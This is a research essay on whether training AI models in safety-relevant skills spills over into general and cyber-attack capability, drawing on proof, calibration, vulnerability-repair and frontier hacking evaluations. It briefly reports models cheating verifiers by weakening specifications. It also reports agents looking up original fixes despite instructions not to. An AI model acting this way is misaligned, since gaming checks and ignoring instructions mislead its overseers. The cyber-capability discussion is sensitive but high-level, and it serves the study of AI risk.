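OpenAI's result is compatible with this because the two groups studied different kinds of safety. Admitting uncertainty is useful in almost the same way in medicine and programming. Avoiding danger in a particular task, however, requires knowing what the dangers are, and a small change in the task can change them. Training may therefore transfer a general willingness to be careful more easily than knowledge of what to be careful about.

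Shen's experiments show both effects. After training with the penalty on resource limits, the model also obeyed other kinds of rule more often. In one set of new tasks, where the evidence needed to release a piece of work changed partway through, the penalty-trained model finished 89.1% of attempts without breaking a rule, versus 53.1% for a copy trained on task reward alone. Both did all the work in every attempt. In a harder set, where an apparent approval created new obligations, the figures were 62.5% and 27.1%. The penalty-trained model still did almost all the work, so its ability carried over more completely than its rule-keeping. Part of its advantage may also come from the comparison copy having learned to break rules.

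### Are the better-behaved models just more capable?

The trait-trained OpenAI model also did better on tests of general capability. Its trait conversations had replaced ordinary training, so one might expect a small loss instead:

| Test | Baseline | Trait-trained | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 71.5% | 76.2% | +4.7 |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2% | 71.0% | +4.8 |
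| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4% | 30.5% | +7.1 |
| Following instructions | 16.4% | 17.6% | +1.2 |

The gains in science and software engineering are statistically significant, and the other two are not. Jagadeesh and colleagues present the scores as evidence that good conduct need not reduce ability, but the gains are also a reason to worry about spillover. Because the baseline is compute-matched, the average capability gain of about 4.5 points is an estimate of ΔG. Taking the average conduct gain of 9.1 points as ΔS, the differential effect is 9.1 − 4.5k, which becomes a reversal if k is above about 2. Points on such different tests aren't really equivalent, so this is only a rough guide to how harmful the extra capability would have to be to cause a reversal.

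Greater ability could also have produced some of the conduct gains. A model that knows more medicine gives fewer false answers about health, and the health gains were especially large on factual accuracy and avoiding errors. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 conduct evaluations and found a weak average correlation of 0.107 between evaluations. When they controlled for a combined score in science, mathematics and software, the correlation fell to 0.063, which was still more than chance would produce. Ability therefore seems to explain some, but not all, of the correlation.

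That adjustment applies to differences between released models, not to the effect of trait training. Capability scores for the run that rewarded general helpfulness would be more informative, because if that model had gained as much ability as the trait-trained one without behaving better, ability could not be the main cause. But the paper gives capability scores only for the main comparison.

Some tests help distinguish a change in conduct from a gain in ability. Greater ability can't help a model solve an impossible coding task, so a model that cheats less on one has changed its conduct. Greater ability could more easily explain why an OpenAI model's conduct scores rose during training in mathematics and coding, although the model may instead have become better at recognising tests.

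## Experiments that train safety-relevant skills

The direct way to look for a reversal is to train a model in a safety-relevant skill and measure which other abilities improve. In 2025 and 2026, researchers trained models to prove programs correct, find counterexamples, judge answers, forecast events, state their confidence and repair vulnerable software. Most wanted to improve the skill itself and measured other abilities only in passing. Few compared the trained model with one given the same amount of other training, a comparison OpenAI did make when it trained models in honesty and related traits.

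### Proving programs correct

A formal proof covers every input to a program, so it can rule out flaws that ordinary tests miss because they check a limited number of inputs. The programmer writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, and a tool called a verifier checks whether the program meets it. The verifier usually needs hints called annotations, such as a note that a loop's counter never passes the end of a list. Most language models are much worse at writing annotations than at programming.

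*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning on two tasks, with verifiers scoring the model's output. In annotation repair, the model receives a correct program and supplies the missing annotations. In code generation, it receives only the specification and writes the program and annotations.

A pass-or-fail reward teaches little when almost every attempt fails. A model can also cheat a verifier, either by weakening the specification or by telling the verifier to assume a step that needs proof. Ma and colleagues designed a score that deals with both problems:

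score = Ω + 2 (for a complete, honest proof) − 1 (for an altered specification) − 3 (for assumed steps)

Ω is the weighted share of the required facts that the model has proved, from 0 to 1. An honest half-finished proof might score 0.5 and a finished one up to 3. A proof that passes only because the model changed the specification scores no more than 0.

The largest models, with 35 billion weights, improved on problems held back from training and on three suites they had never practised:

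| Test | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench (same source as the training problems) | 67.4% → 76.7% | 66.1% → 93.5% |
| HumanEval-Dafny | 54.5% → 70.0% | 67.9% → 92.4% |
| HumanEval-Nagini | 23.1% → 36.4% | 40.7% → 54.4% |
| HumanEval-Verus | 9.5% → 13.1% | 17.2% → 36.6% |

Dafny, Nagini and Verus are different verifiers. The Nagini scores come from a second model, which Ma and colleagues trained on proofs about real Python projects. The Verus scores come from the model trained on Dafny, although Verus checks Rust programs and that training included no Rust. These models evidently learned something about proofs beyond the conventions of one benchmark.

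Annotation repair is a better measure of what a trained model can do alone, because in code generation a separate proof specialist could finish the model's proofs. Without the specialist, the DafnyBench score was 88.7% instead of 93.5%.

All of this is transfer from one kind of proof to another, and the effect on ordinary coding is much less clear. Ma and colleagues also trained a model to fix bugs in real projects, and the share of held-out bugs it fixed rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. But they rewarded it for fixing such bugs, so the gain is in a trained skill. The model had already trained on proofs when it scored 59.6%, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of proof training on its coding. A simple test of spillover would score the model before and after proof training on HumanEval's original Python problems, from which the three unseen suites derive. The main results include neither this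 test nor a test of attack skill.

In their one well-matched comparison, Ma and colleagues trained a model on the same tasks, with the same settings and number of steps, but with a pass-or-fail reward. It reached 75.2% in annotation repair and 71.0% in code generation. This shows that partial credit helped, mostly in code generation, but calculating ΔG requires knowing what the model would have learned from other tasks, which this comparison doesn't measure.

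### Finding counterexamples

A model that helps with safety research should be able to find the flaw in a plausible argument, including one by another model. It can practise this by disproving false theorems. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, made 4,707 false theorems by removing one condition from true ones. To illustrate, every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 is bounded if the interval includes its endpoints. Without that condition the claim is false, because 1/x grows without limit near 0. The model had to produce such a counterexample, which a program then checked.

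Zouak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate counterexamples and then used reinforcement learning with two rewards. One gave partial credit for meeting some of the theorem's conditions, while the other gave credit only for making the theorem's conclusion false. Averaged over four training runs, success on new false theorems rose from 30% to 49% with partial credit and to 46% without it.

Before training, the model recognised 27% of a set of true theorems as true when given the training prompt, but after imitation alone it recognised none. Reinforcement learning with partial credit brought the figure back up to 33%, and the stricter reward raised it to 66%. Partial credit did worse because an invalid counterexample could earn up to 0.35, while declining to give one was penalised by 0.20. Under the stricter reward both scored zero, so the scoring no longer favoured inventing a counterexample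 when the model was unsure. Partial credit helped in Ma and colleagues' proofs, but here it taught a model meant to check arguments to reject good ones.

The training also raised scores on ordinary mathematics:

| Test | Starting model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
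| MMLU college mathematics | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.70–0.72 |

Zouak and colleagues put more trust in the 5-point gain on GSM8K than in the 52-point gain on MATH500. The starting model scored only 0.13 on MATH500, largely because it didn't follow the answer template. Imitation fixed that, and 42 of the 52 points came before reinforcement learning began. On GSM8K, the starting model already gave its answers in the right form and imitation added nothing, so the later gain is better evidence of improved reasoning.

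Part of the 5-point gain on GSM8K may come from the model learning to finish its answers within the token limit. When asked directly whether true theorems were true, the starting model ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict on 62% of them, and it may have done the same on some GSM8K problems. The experiment also had no comparison model given the same amount of training on ordinary mathematics, which might have raised the GSM8K score by as much or more. A developer choosing between the two kinds of training could therefore see zero or negative benefit on GSM8K from choosing this one over ordinary mathematics.

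### Choosing the best of several answers

A model that can tell good answers from bad ones could help people supervise other models. The researchers behind *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* trained a model with 1.7 billion weights to do this. They showed it a problem with between 2 and 16 proposed solutions, at most half of them correct, and rewarded it for picking a correct one. These are the percentages of problems for which each selector found a correct solution among the model's own attempts:

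| Selector | Mathematics (average of three tests) | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.9 | 34.7 |
| Trained on mathematics | 51.8 | 36.5 |
| Trained on code | 42.6 | 36.8 |
| Best possible choice | 61.1 | 45.6 |

Code training added 4.7 points in mathematics, while mathematics training added only 1.7 points in programming, because even direct practice barely improved the choice between programs. Relative to direct training, however, mathematics training transferred better. It produced 82% of the gain that code training did in programming, whereas code training produced 34% of the gain that mathematics training did in mathematics.

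These figures measure transfer between two kinds of judging. The experiment didn't test whether the trained selector also became better at solving problems. But skill at selecting solutions adds to general capability more directly, because a system that writes eight solutions and picks the best one solves more problems than one that writes a single solution. On the 2024 AIME, the small model solved 45.4% of problems in a single attempt and 65.0% when the mathematics-trained selector chose among several. The same selector raised the accuracy of a model with 8 billion weights from 76.3% to 85.8%.

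As a model gets better at judging answers, anyone can get better results from other models by using it as a judge. A benchmark that gives the trained model one attempt at each problem would not measure this effect.

### Forecasting and confidence

Good forecasts could warn people about risks earlier. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion weights, on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. For each event, the model searched news from before a given date and reported a probability for every outcome. The reward was based on the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better. On later events, accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5%, and the Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. On a second forecasting benchmark, accuracy rose from 51.3% to 57.9%.

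Ye and colleagues swapped the evidence that different versions of the model had gathered to find out what had improved. Training had improved both the model's search for evidence and the probabilities it drew from that evidence. Better search would be useful in almost any research, so one would expect some spillover, but both benchmarks measure only forecasting.

The study also found that GRPO's division by the standard deviation can distort the probabilities. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the standard deviation of the scores for the model's attempts is twice as large when the event happens as when it doesn't. The division then halves the weight of cases where it happens, so training pushes the model's estimate towards 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.30), or 54%, instead of 70%. Ye and colleagues left out the division, and their tests confirmed that including it made the probabilities worse while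 hardly changing how often the model's favoured outcome was right.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 50,000 forecasting questions, which other models had written from news articles. They report that its calibration also improved on popular benchmarks unrelated to forecasting. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), notes that nobody has yet tested whether the gains carry over to live markets or expert tournaments.

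Calibration is one of the few skills here with a good comparison. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence q with each answer and used the reward

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 60% chance of being right can expect 0.36 if it says 60% but only 0.20 if it claims to be certain, so honesty pays best. The reward also pays for accuracy. With honest confidence, the expected reward is the square of the chance of being right, so it rises from 0.36 at 60% to 0.64 at 80%.

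They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B with this reward and another with an ordinary reward for correct answers. Both practised on the same 20,000 questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. The averages on six other sets of questions, including mathematics and science, were:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 53.9% | 0.46 |
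| Calibration reward | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Ordinary training made the model more overconfident on unfamiliar questions. With the calibration reward, the error was less than half as large and accuracy was only 2.3 points higher. This is the most encouraging result from reinforcement learning in this group because calibration carried over to other subjects much more than accuracy did. It also agrees with the comparisons of released models, in which calibration error was largely unrelated to general capability.

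Better calibration doesn't carry over to other subjects with every reward, though. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trained models on trivia questions and tested them on both trivia and school mathematics. A Brier-based reward reduced the calibration error on trivia from 42.0% to 15.7%, but the error in mathematics went from 32.2% to 33.3%. A reward that used a confidence target based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a model's predictions are, reduced the error to 7.2% on trivia and 3.2% in mathematics. A developer who tested calibration only on trivia would have concluded that both rewards worked.

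### Repairing vulnerable software

Spillover could do the most harm in software security, because attackers and defenders both need to understand the same flaws. Current models are already fairly good at defence. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) gave eleven agents real software projects with hidden flaws, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, repaired 67% of them at the first attempt. They also explain that defence is harder to score because a repair has to remove every instance of the flaw without breaking the program, whereas an attack only has to work. An environment for defence therefore needs a more careful grader than one for attack.

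A small amount of targeted training can improve a model's attack skill. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, trained models to imitate 486 successful attempts at hacking-competition challenges. Scores on three benchmarks of such challenges rose by up to 9.9 points, and the best model, with 32 billion weights, solved 31.9%. Researchers who train defensive skills therefore have good reason to check whether they are also improving attack skill unintentionally. The main results of the next three studies include no such check.

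In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model to write secure code from the start. In each of their 679 tasks, the model has to implement a feature that once contained a vulnerability in a real project, without being warned of the risk. One set of tests checks whether the feature works, and another checks whether it is secure. The team trained Qwen3.5-4B to imitate a larger model's solutions that passed both sets.

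| Test | Code that works | Code that works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| Python (186 tasks) | 12.9% → 28.0% | 2.1% → 5.9% |
| JavaScript and TypeScript (82 tasks) | 12.2% → 36.6% | 0% → 8.5% |

The gain in working code is about three times the gain in secure code. In counts, secure solutions rose from 4 to 18, while working solutions with a vulnerability rose from 30 to 64. The secure share of the model's working code rose from 12% to 22%, but with so few tasks this could be chance. No copy of the model was trained on ordinary programming tasks for comparison, so some or all of the security gain may come from general coding practice.

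Secure coding may still be worth training separately, because it seems to improve little as models become more capable. GPT 5.6 Sol, which is far more capable than the small trained model, wrote working code for 84.4% of the Python tasks. Only about a quarter of that code was secure, compared with 21% of the small model's working code.

Graders for these tasks also need care. Wang and colleagues found that human-written security tests rejected 16.7% of secure solutions, usually because they required a detail of the original fix. Their own tests, which check whether an attack still works, rejected 2.8%. In 16% of 5,174 runs where agents could see a project's history, the agents looked up the original fix despite instructions not to. Reinforcement learning in such an environment would reward this behavior, so Wang and colleagues removed the history from their tasks.

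Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Building*, improved an agent's ability to repair vulnerabilities by having a second model study its failures and rewrite its harness, leaving the agent's own model unchanged. On SEC-bench, this raised Gemma-4-31B's repair rate from 45.5% to 77.7% after 190 training attempts. Reinforcement learning on the same vulnerabilities needed 1,408 attempts to match that. A smaller Gemma model almost never succeeded, so reinforcement learning produced no significant gain even after 3,584 attempts. A new harness raised the smaller model's repair rate from 4.8% to 40.8%.

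The new harness, like a detachable adapter, leaves the original model unchanged, but it may help with more than repair. Much of the larger model's improvement came from interrupting it when it repeated commands and making it write down its hypothesis before acting. Both interventions would help in many long tasks, possibly including attacks, but all three benchmarks in the study measure repair.

The tasks also supply an input that triggers the flaw, so the agent practises fixing flaws more than finding them. This training may be less useful to an attacker than training on the audits in CWE-bench, where the agent has to find the flaws itself. A developer could test this by training one model on each kind of task and comparing the models' attack skills.

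### Repair training against general practice

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Factory*, provide the best comparison for a defensive skill. They built more than 1,000 repair tasks from public records of known vulnerabilities and trained Qwen3-32B to imitate Claude Opus 4.5's attempts at them. Another copy imitated the same number of attempts at general command-line tasks from a collection called SETA. LiveCVEBench and PatchEval measure repair, while Terminal-Bench covers many kinds of command-line work:

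| Training examples | LiveCVEBench | PatchEval | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 5.7% | 12.5% |
| 4,000 general | 21.7% | 14.6% | 27.5% |
| 3,000 repair | 31.1% | 19.8% | 31.3% |
| 4,000 repair | 35.8% | 23.6% | 28.8% |

The paper's abstract gives a repair score of 35.8% and a Terminal-Bench score of 31.3%, but these come from different runs.

General practice alone raised the LiveCVEBench score by 16.4 points, more than half of the 30.5 points that the larger repair run added. The starting model took about 16 steps per task and submitted fixes without checking them, while the trained models took about 58 steps and ran tests. An agent can learn to take more steps and test its work from almost any command-line task, which is a likely reason that general practice helped.

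### Spillover by skill

The table gathers the main result for each skill. The last column says whether the study's main results include a test of hazardous capability.

| Skill and study | Training | Change in the skill | Change elsewhere | Compared with | Hazard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving code correct (Ma and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning | 54.5% → 70.0%, unseen Dafny suite | No general test | Starting model | No |
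| Finding counterexamples (Zouak and colleagues) | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 30% → 49% | GSM8K, 83% → 88% | Starting model | No |
| Choosing mathematics answers (*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*) | Reinforcement learning | 37.9% → 51.8% | Choosing programs, 34.7% → 36.5% | Untrained selector | No |
| Forecasting (Ye and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning | 41.6% → 50.5% | Forecasting tests only | Starting model | No |
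| Calibration (Damani and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning | Error, 0.46 → 0.21 | Accuracy, 53.9% → 56.2% | Same questions, ordinary reward | No |
| Writing secure code (Wang and colleagues) | Imitation | 2.1% → 5.9%, Python | Working code, 12.9% → 28.0% | Starting model | No |
| Repair with a new harness (Lbath and colleagues) | None (weights unchanged) | 45.5% → 77.7% | Repair tests only | Original harness | No |
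| Repair (Luo and colleagues) | Imitation | 21.7% → 35.8% | Terminal-Bench, 27.5% → 28.8% | Same number of general examples | No |
| Attack, for contrast (Zhuo and colleagues) | Imitation | Up to 9.9 points | Attack tests only | Other models | Yes |

Only the vulnerability-repair study compares training on a safety-relevant skill with an equal amount of training on different material. The calibration study matches the questions and changes the reward, which is a useful comparison for a developer who would have trained on those questions anyway. The studies of counterexamples, forecasting and secure coding have no matched comparison that could reveal spillover. Ma and colleagues' matched run used the same proof tasks, so it can't reveal spillover either.

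None of the studies of protective skills in the table reports testing for hazardous capability. This gap matters more for software repair than for calibration. The table also has no row for alignment research itself. Checking proofs, finding counterexamples and judging answers are parts of that work. But a model that practised complete research projects would also write code and plan and run experiments, so it might show much more spillover.

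### Applying the formula

Luo and colleagues' study is the best case for applying the earlier formula, D = ΔS − kΔG. It used imitation, so it is only a rough guide to reinforcement learning on the same tasks. Taking LiveCVEBench as the safety-relevant skill and Terminal-Bench as a stand-in for general capability, the two possible comparisons give very different answers:

| Repair-trained model compared with | ΔS | ΔG | D | Reversal if k is above |
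|---|---|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 30.50 | 16.25 | 30.50 − 16.25k | 1.9 |
| The model trained on general tasks | 14.10 | 1.25 | 14.10 − 1.25k | 11.3 |

The first row applies if the compute would otherwise have gone unused, and the second applies if the repair tasks replace general command-line practice. Replacing that practice cuts the safety gain by about half and the spillover by more than 90%. In the second case, a developer could still favour the repair tasks even if they thought each point of general capability did ten times as much harm as a point of repair skill did good.

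That conclusion is fragile because Terminal-Bench has only 80 tasks, so a ΔG of 1.25 points is a difference of one task. If the two models' results are treated as independent, the 95% interval for ΔG runs from about −13 to +15 points, and at the upper end a reversal would occur once k exceeded about 0.9. The run with 3,000 repair examples solved just two more Terminal-Bench tasks than the larger run, yet its threshold is only 2.5 (ΔS = 9.36, ΔG = 3.75).

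Terminal-Bench is also a poor substitute for a broad set of benchmarks. The general copy trained on command-line tasks much like those in the test, so it should do best there. On mathematics, science or office work, the repair-trained model might be further ahead or behind.

The largest unknown is the change in hazardous capability. The fuller formula subtracts hΔH to account for it, but none of the three benchmarks in the comparison measures attack skill. Suppose k is 2 and h is 4, as in the earlier invented cases. D is then 11.6 − 4ΔH, which would become negative if repair training raised attack skill by over 2.9 points more than general practice did. Zhuo and colleagues obtained gains several times that size by training for attack directly. Training for repair would presumably add less, but 2.9 points is a small margin.

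Values for k and h have to come from judgement, but ΔG and ΔH can be measured with more tests. Luo and colleagues have released their code, data and models, so another group could run those tests without rebuilding the repair tasks.

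## What developers report about frontier models

The controlled experiments mostly used small models. Evidence about the largest models comes from the companies that train them and from outsiders who test the finished models. Developers rarely disclose everything they trained a model on. The most detailed accounts concern computer security, because in spring 2026 Anthropic published results on two models' ability to find and exploit security flaws.

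### A lead that lasted about a month

In February 2026, Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for security flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser. The model found 22 in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it had fixed in all of 2025.

Anthropic then tested whether the model could write working exploits for the flaws it had found. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to take control of a system. The model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and only in a test environment with some of the browser's protections removed. In early March, the company said that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them", which gave defenders the advantage. It also warned that the gap was unlikely to last very long.

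Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the Firefox experiment with the new model, which produced working exploits 181 times and got partway in another 29 attempts. They had been testing the model for about a month by the time it was announced, so Anthropic may have had a model that closed the gap within days of describing that gap. The company at first gave access only to selected firms and open-source developers so they could secure important software before similar models became common.

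In the earlier timing calculation, defenders got their tool one month before attackers got theirs. The real lead was about as long. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Mozilla treated the reports as a kind of security incident, put several engineering teams on them and released fixes on 24 February. Mozilla had patched all the flaws by the time Mythos Preview could exploit them in the test.

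Most open-source projects have far fewer staff than Mozilla. In April, more than 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, partly because people check each serious report before passing it on. Defenders' speed therefore depended on human review as well as on the model's skill at writing patches. Training that improves this skill may help security less than one would expect from benchmark scores, unless maintainers can also review and release the fixes.

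### An ability nobody asked for

Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits. They attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and say that the same improvements made the model substantially better at patching vulnerabilities. If so, ordinary capability training caused hazardous spillover on a large scale.

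The number of steps in each task may explain why a general improvement closed the gap so suddenly. In an invented example, a repair takes 5 steps, an exploit takes 20, and a model gets each step right 80% of the time. The model completes 33% of repairs and 1% of exploits, so defence seems well ahead. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model completes 77% of repairs, a little more than double the earlier rate, and 36% of exploits, about 30 times the earlier rate.

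Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) fit this pattern. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer that counted only finished attacks would have missed that Opus 4.6 could already complete half of the steps on average.

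Anthropic's account is harder to check. "Explicitly" could mean that the company used no security tasks at all, or only that it never set out to teach the model to attack systems. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, traced its own model's hacking skill to security-related text in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement-learning mixture, according to Maier's summary in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Maier nevertheless writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. Anthropic's statement might be true in the same loose sense.

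Anthropic also has an interest in this version of events. If dangerous skill follows from general progress, the company bears less responsibility for it, and a model too powerful to release widely is good publicity. However, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI similarly sees hacking ability across the field increasingly emerging as a by-product of gains in autonomy and programming. This makes Anthropic's account more credible, but to confirm it, the company would have to train a second Mythos for comparison, without any security material or without much of its coding practice. Nobody has published such an experiment for a model of this class.

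### How big was the jump?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same spring, was about three months ahead. Some sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about equal to it, or had relied on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum.

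The size of the improvement depends on the test. The Firefox count rose about ninetyfold. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report a roughly tenfold rise on ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws in widely used software. Opus 4.6 exploited the intended flaw in 15 cases and Mythos Preview in 157.

Epoch AI found much weaker evidence of a jump in the ability to find flaws. At 21 organisations, the number of recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model found more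 than earlier tools had.

So attack skill probably improved more than the ability to find flaws, which defenders also need. Calculating the differential effect would also require knowing how much patching improved. Epoch AI's index doesn't measure this, because its only benchmark explicitly about defence tests whether a model can write rules for detecting intruders. Exploit writing also helps defenders, because exploiting a suspected flaw confirms that it is real. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms. This saves defenders time, so each extra point of exploit skill does somewhat less harm than it seems to.

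Later models have gone well past Mythos Preview. AISI runs its tests on "ranges", simulated networks that a model has to take over by itself:

| AISI's report | Model | Range | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones (small, weakly defended) | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | 3 of 10 |
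| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy (hardened) | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The May figures come from Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026), and the number of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs comes from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy, unlike the April range, has stronger security controls and no route planted by its builders. Eight months passed between the first success on the April range and reliable success on Zero Energy. The December tests ran with the models' safeguards off, no security team watching, and a head start from a setup error, so they don't establish that a member of the public could do the same to a real company.

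AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in November 2025 that the length of security tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 the institute shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend too. A developer that hopes to put defenders ahead by training a model to patch vulnerabilities must therefore keep up with cyber capabilities that change within months.

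### Moonshot's attempt to hold hacking skill back

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains at once, and it improved in every one. Maier reports that the model also got steadily better at hacking, meaning finding and exploiting flaws, as this training increased.

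Anyone can modify an open-weight model, and its developer can't recall it. Moonshot therefore removed security-related data from two stages, the reinforcement learning and the mid-training that comes before it, and kept general coding tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot also trained a version without the removal and gave both versions the same internal test of exploiting real flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

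| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (a rival open model) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

This is a rare comparison of two versions of one frontier-size model. The new training raised the score by 57.2 points with the security data included and by 47.7 points with it removed, so that data accounted for only about a sixth of the gain.

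The true share may be larger, because the test lets a model try each task three times, and scores near 100% have little room to differ. If every task were equally hard, the attempts were independent and K3 also had three tries, the three Kimi scores would correspond to per-attempt success rates of about 13%, 43% and 54%. By that measure, the removal prevented about 28% of the gain.

Either way, most of the increase remained. Some of it must come from better coding and planning, as Anthropic says of Mythos Preview. But the filters may also have missed some security material, and K3.1 Pro inherited whatever K3 had learned about security in its original pretraining. Moonshot's experiment can't separate these causes. Neither Constantin nor Maier gives the unfiltered version's scores in ordinary coding or in repairing flaws, so we can't tell how much removing the security material affected those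 skills. A model with less security training is probably worse at repair too.

The removal did keep K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's model on Moonshot's own test, roughly as the company had promised. Independent tests of absolute ability are less reassuring. The US standards agency NIST found that the earlier K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the filtered K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new ranges with stronger security, though neither model completed the hardest range. Epoch AI had judged Mythos 5 modestly better at security tasks than Mythos Preview. So even with the removal, anyone could by November download a model with a level of ability that Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release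 in April.

### Where filtering works better

Filtering has done better against hazards that depend on specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing biology text that could help someone make a weapon. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. The effect lasted through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few dozen steps.

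However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. This helps explain Moonshot's weaker result. In its test, the model receives the program's source code and a short hint about the flaw, so it already has most of the necessary facts. It still needs to be able to read code, plan and test its work, which ordinary programming tasks teach. Moonshot also filtered only the later stages, while O'Brien and colleagues filtered everything from the start.

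Filters need labels, and security text is hard to label because a description of a fixed flaw helps both people repairing similar programs and people attacking copies that haven't been updated. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a method that tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does. They reserved some of the model's weights for one subject, updated only those weights on passages labelled with that subject, and deleted them after training. Passages on the subject that the labels missed also tended to rely on the reserved weights, so the rest of the model learned less about it.

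They used the method to remove one language from a bilingual model and biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, the method removed more of the target knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge. Restoring the removed knowledge also took seven times as many training steps as it did after a common method for making a trained model forget. The models were small, though, and a language or a school subject is easier to separate from everything else than a way of working with code is.

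Software repair tasks are security data, so a filter like Moonshot's would probably remove them along with the attack material. Reserved weights might instead allow a developer to train a model on repair, give the complete model to trusted defenders, and publish a version without those weights. How much attack skill the published version would lose depends on how much of that skill is specific to security. If exploit writing comes mainly from general coding ability and persistence, as Anthropic believes, most of it would remain.
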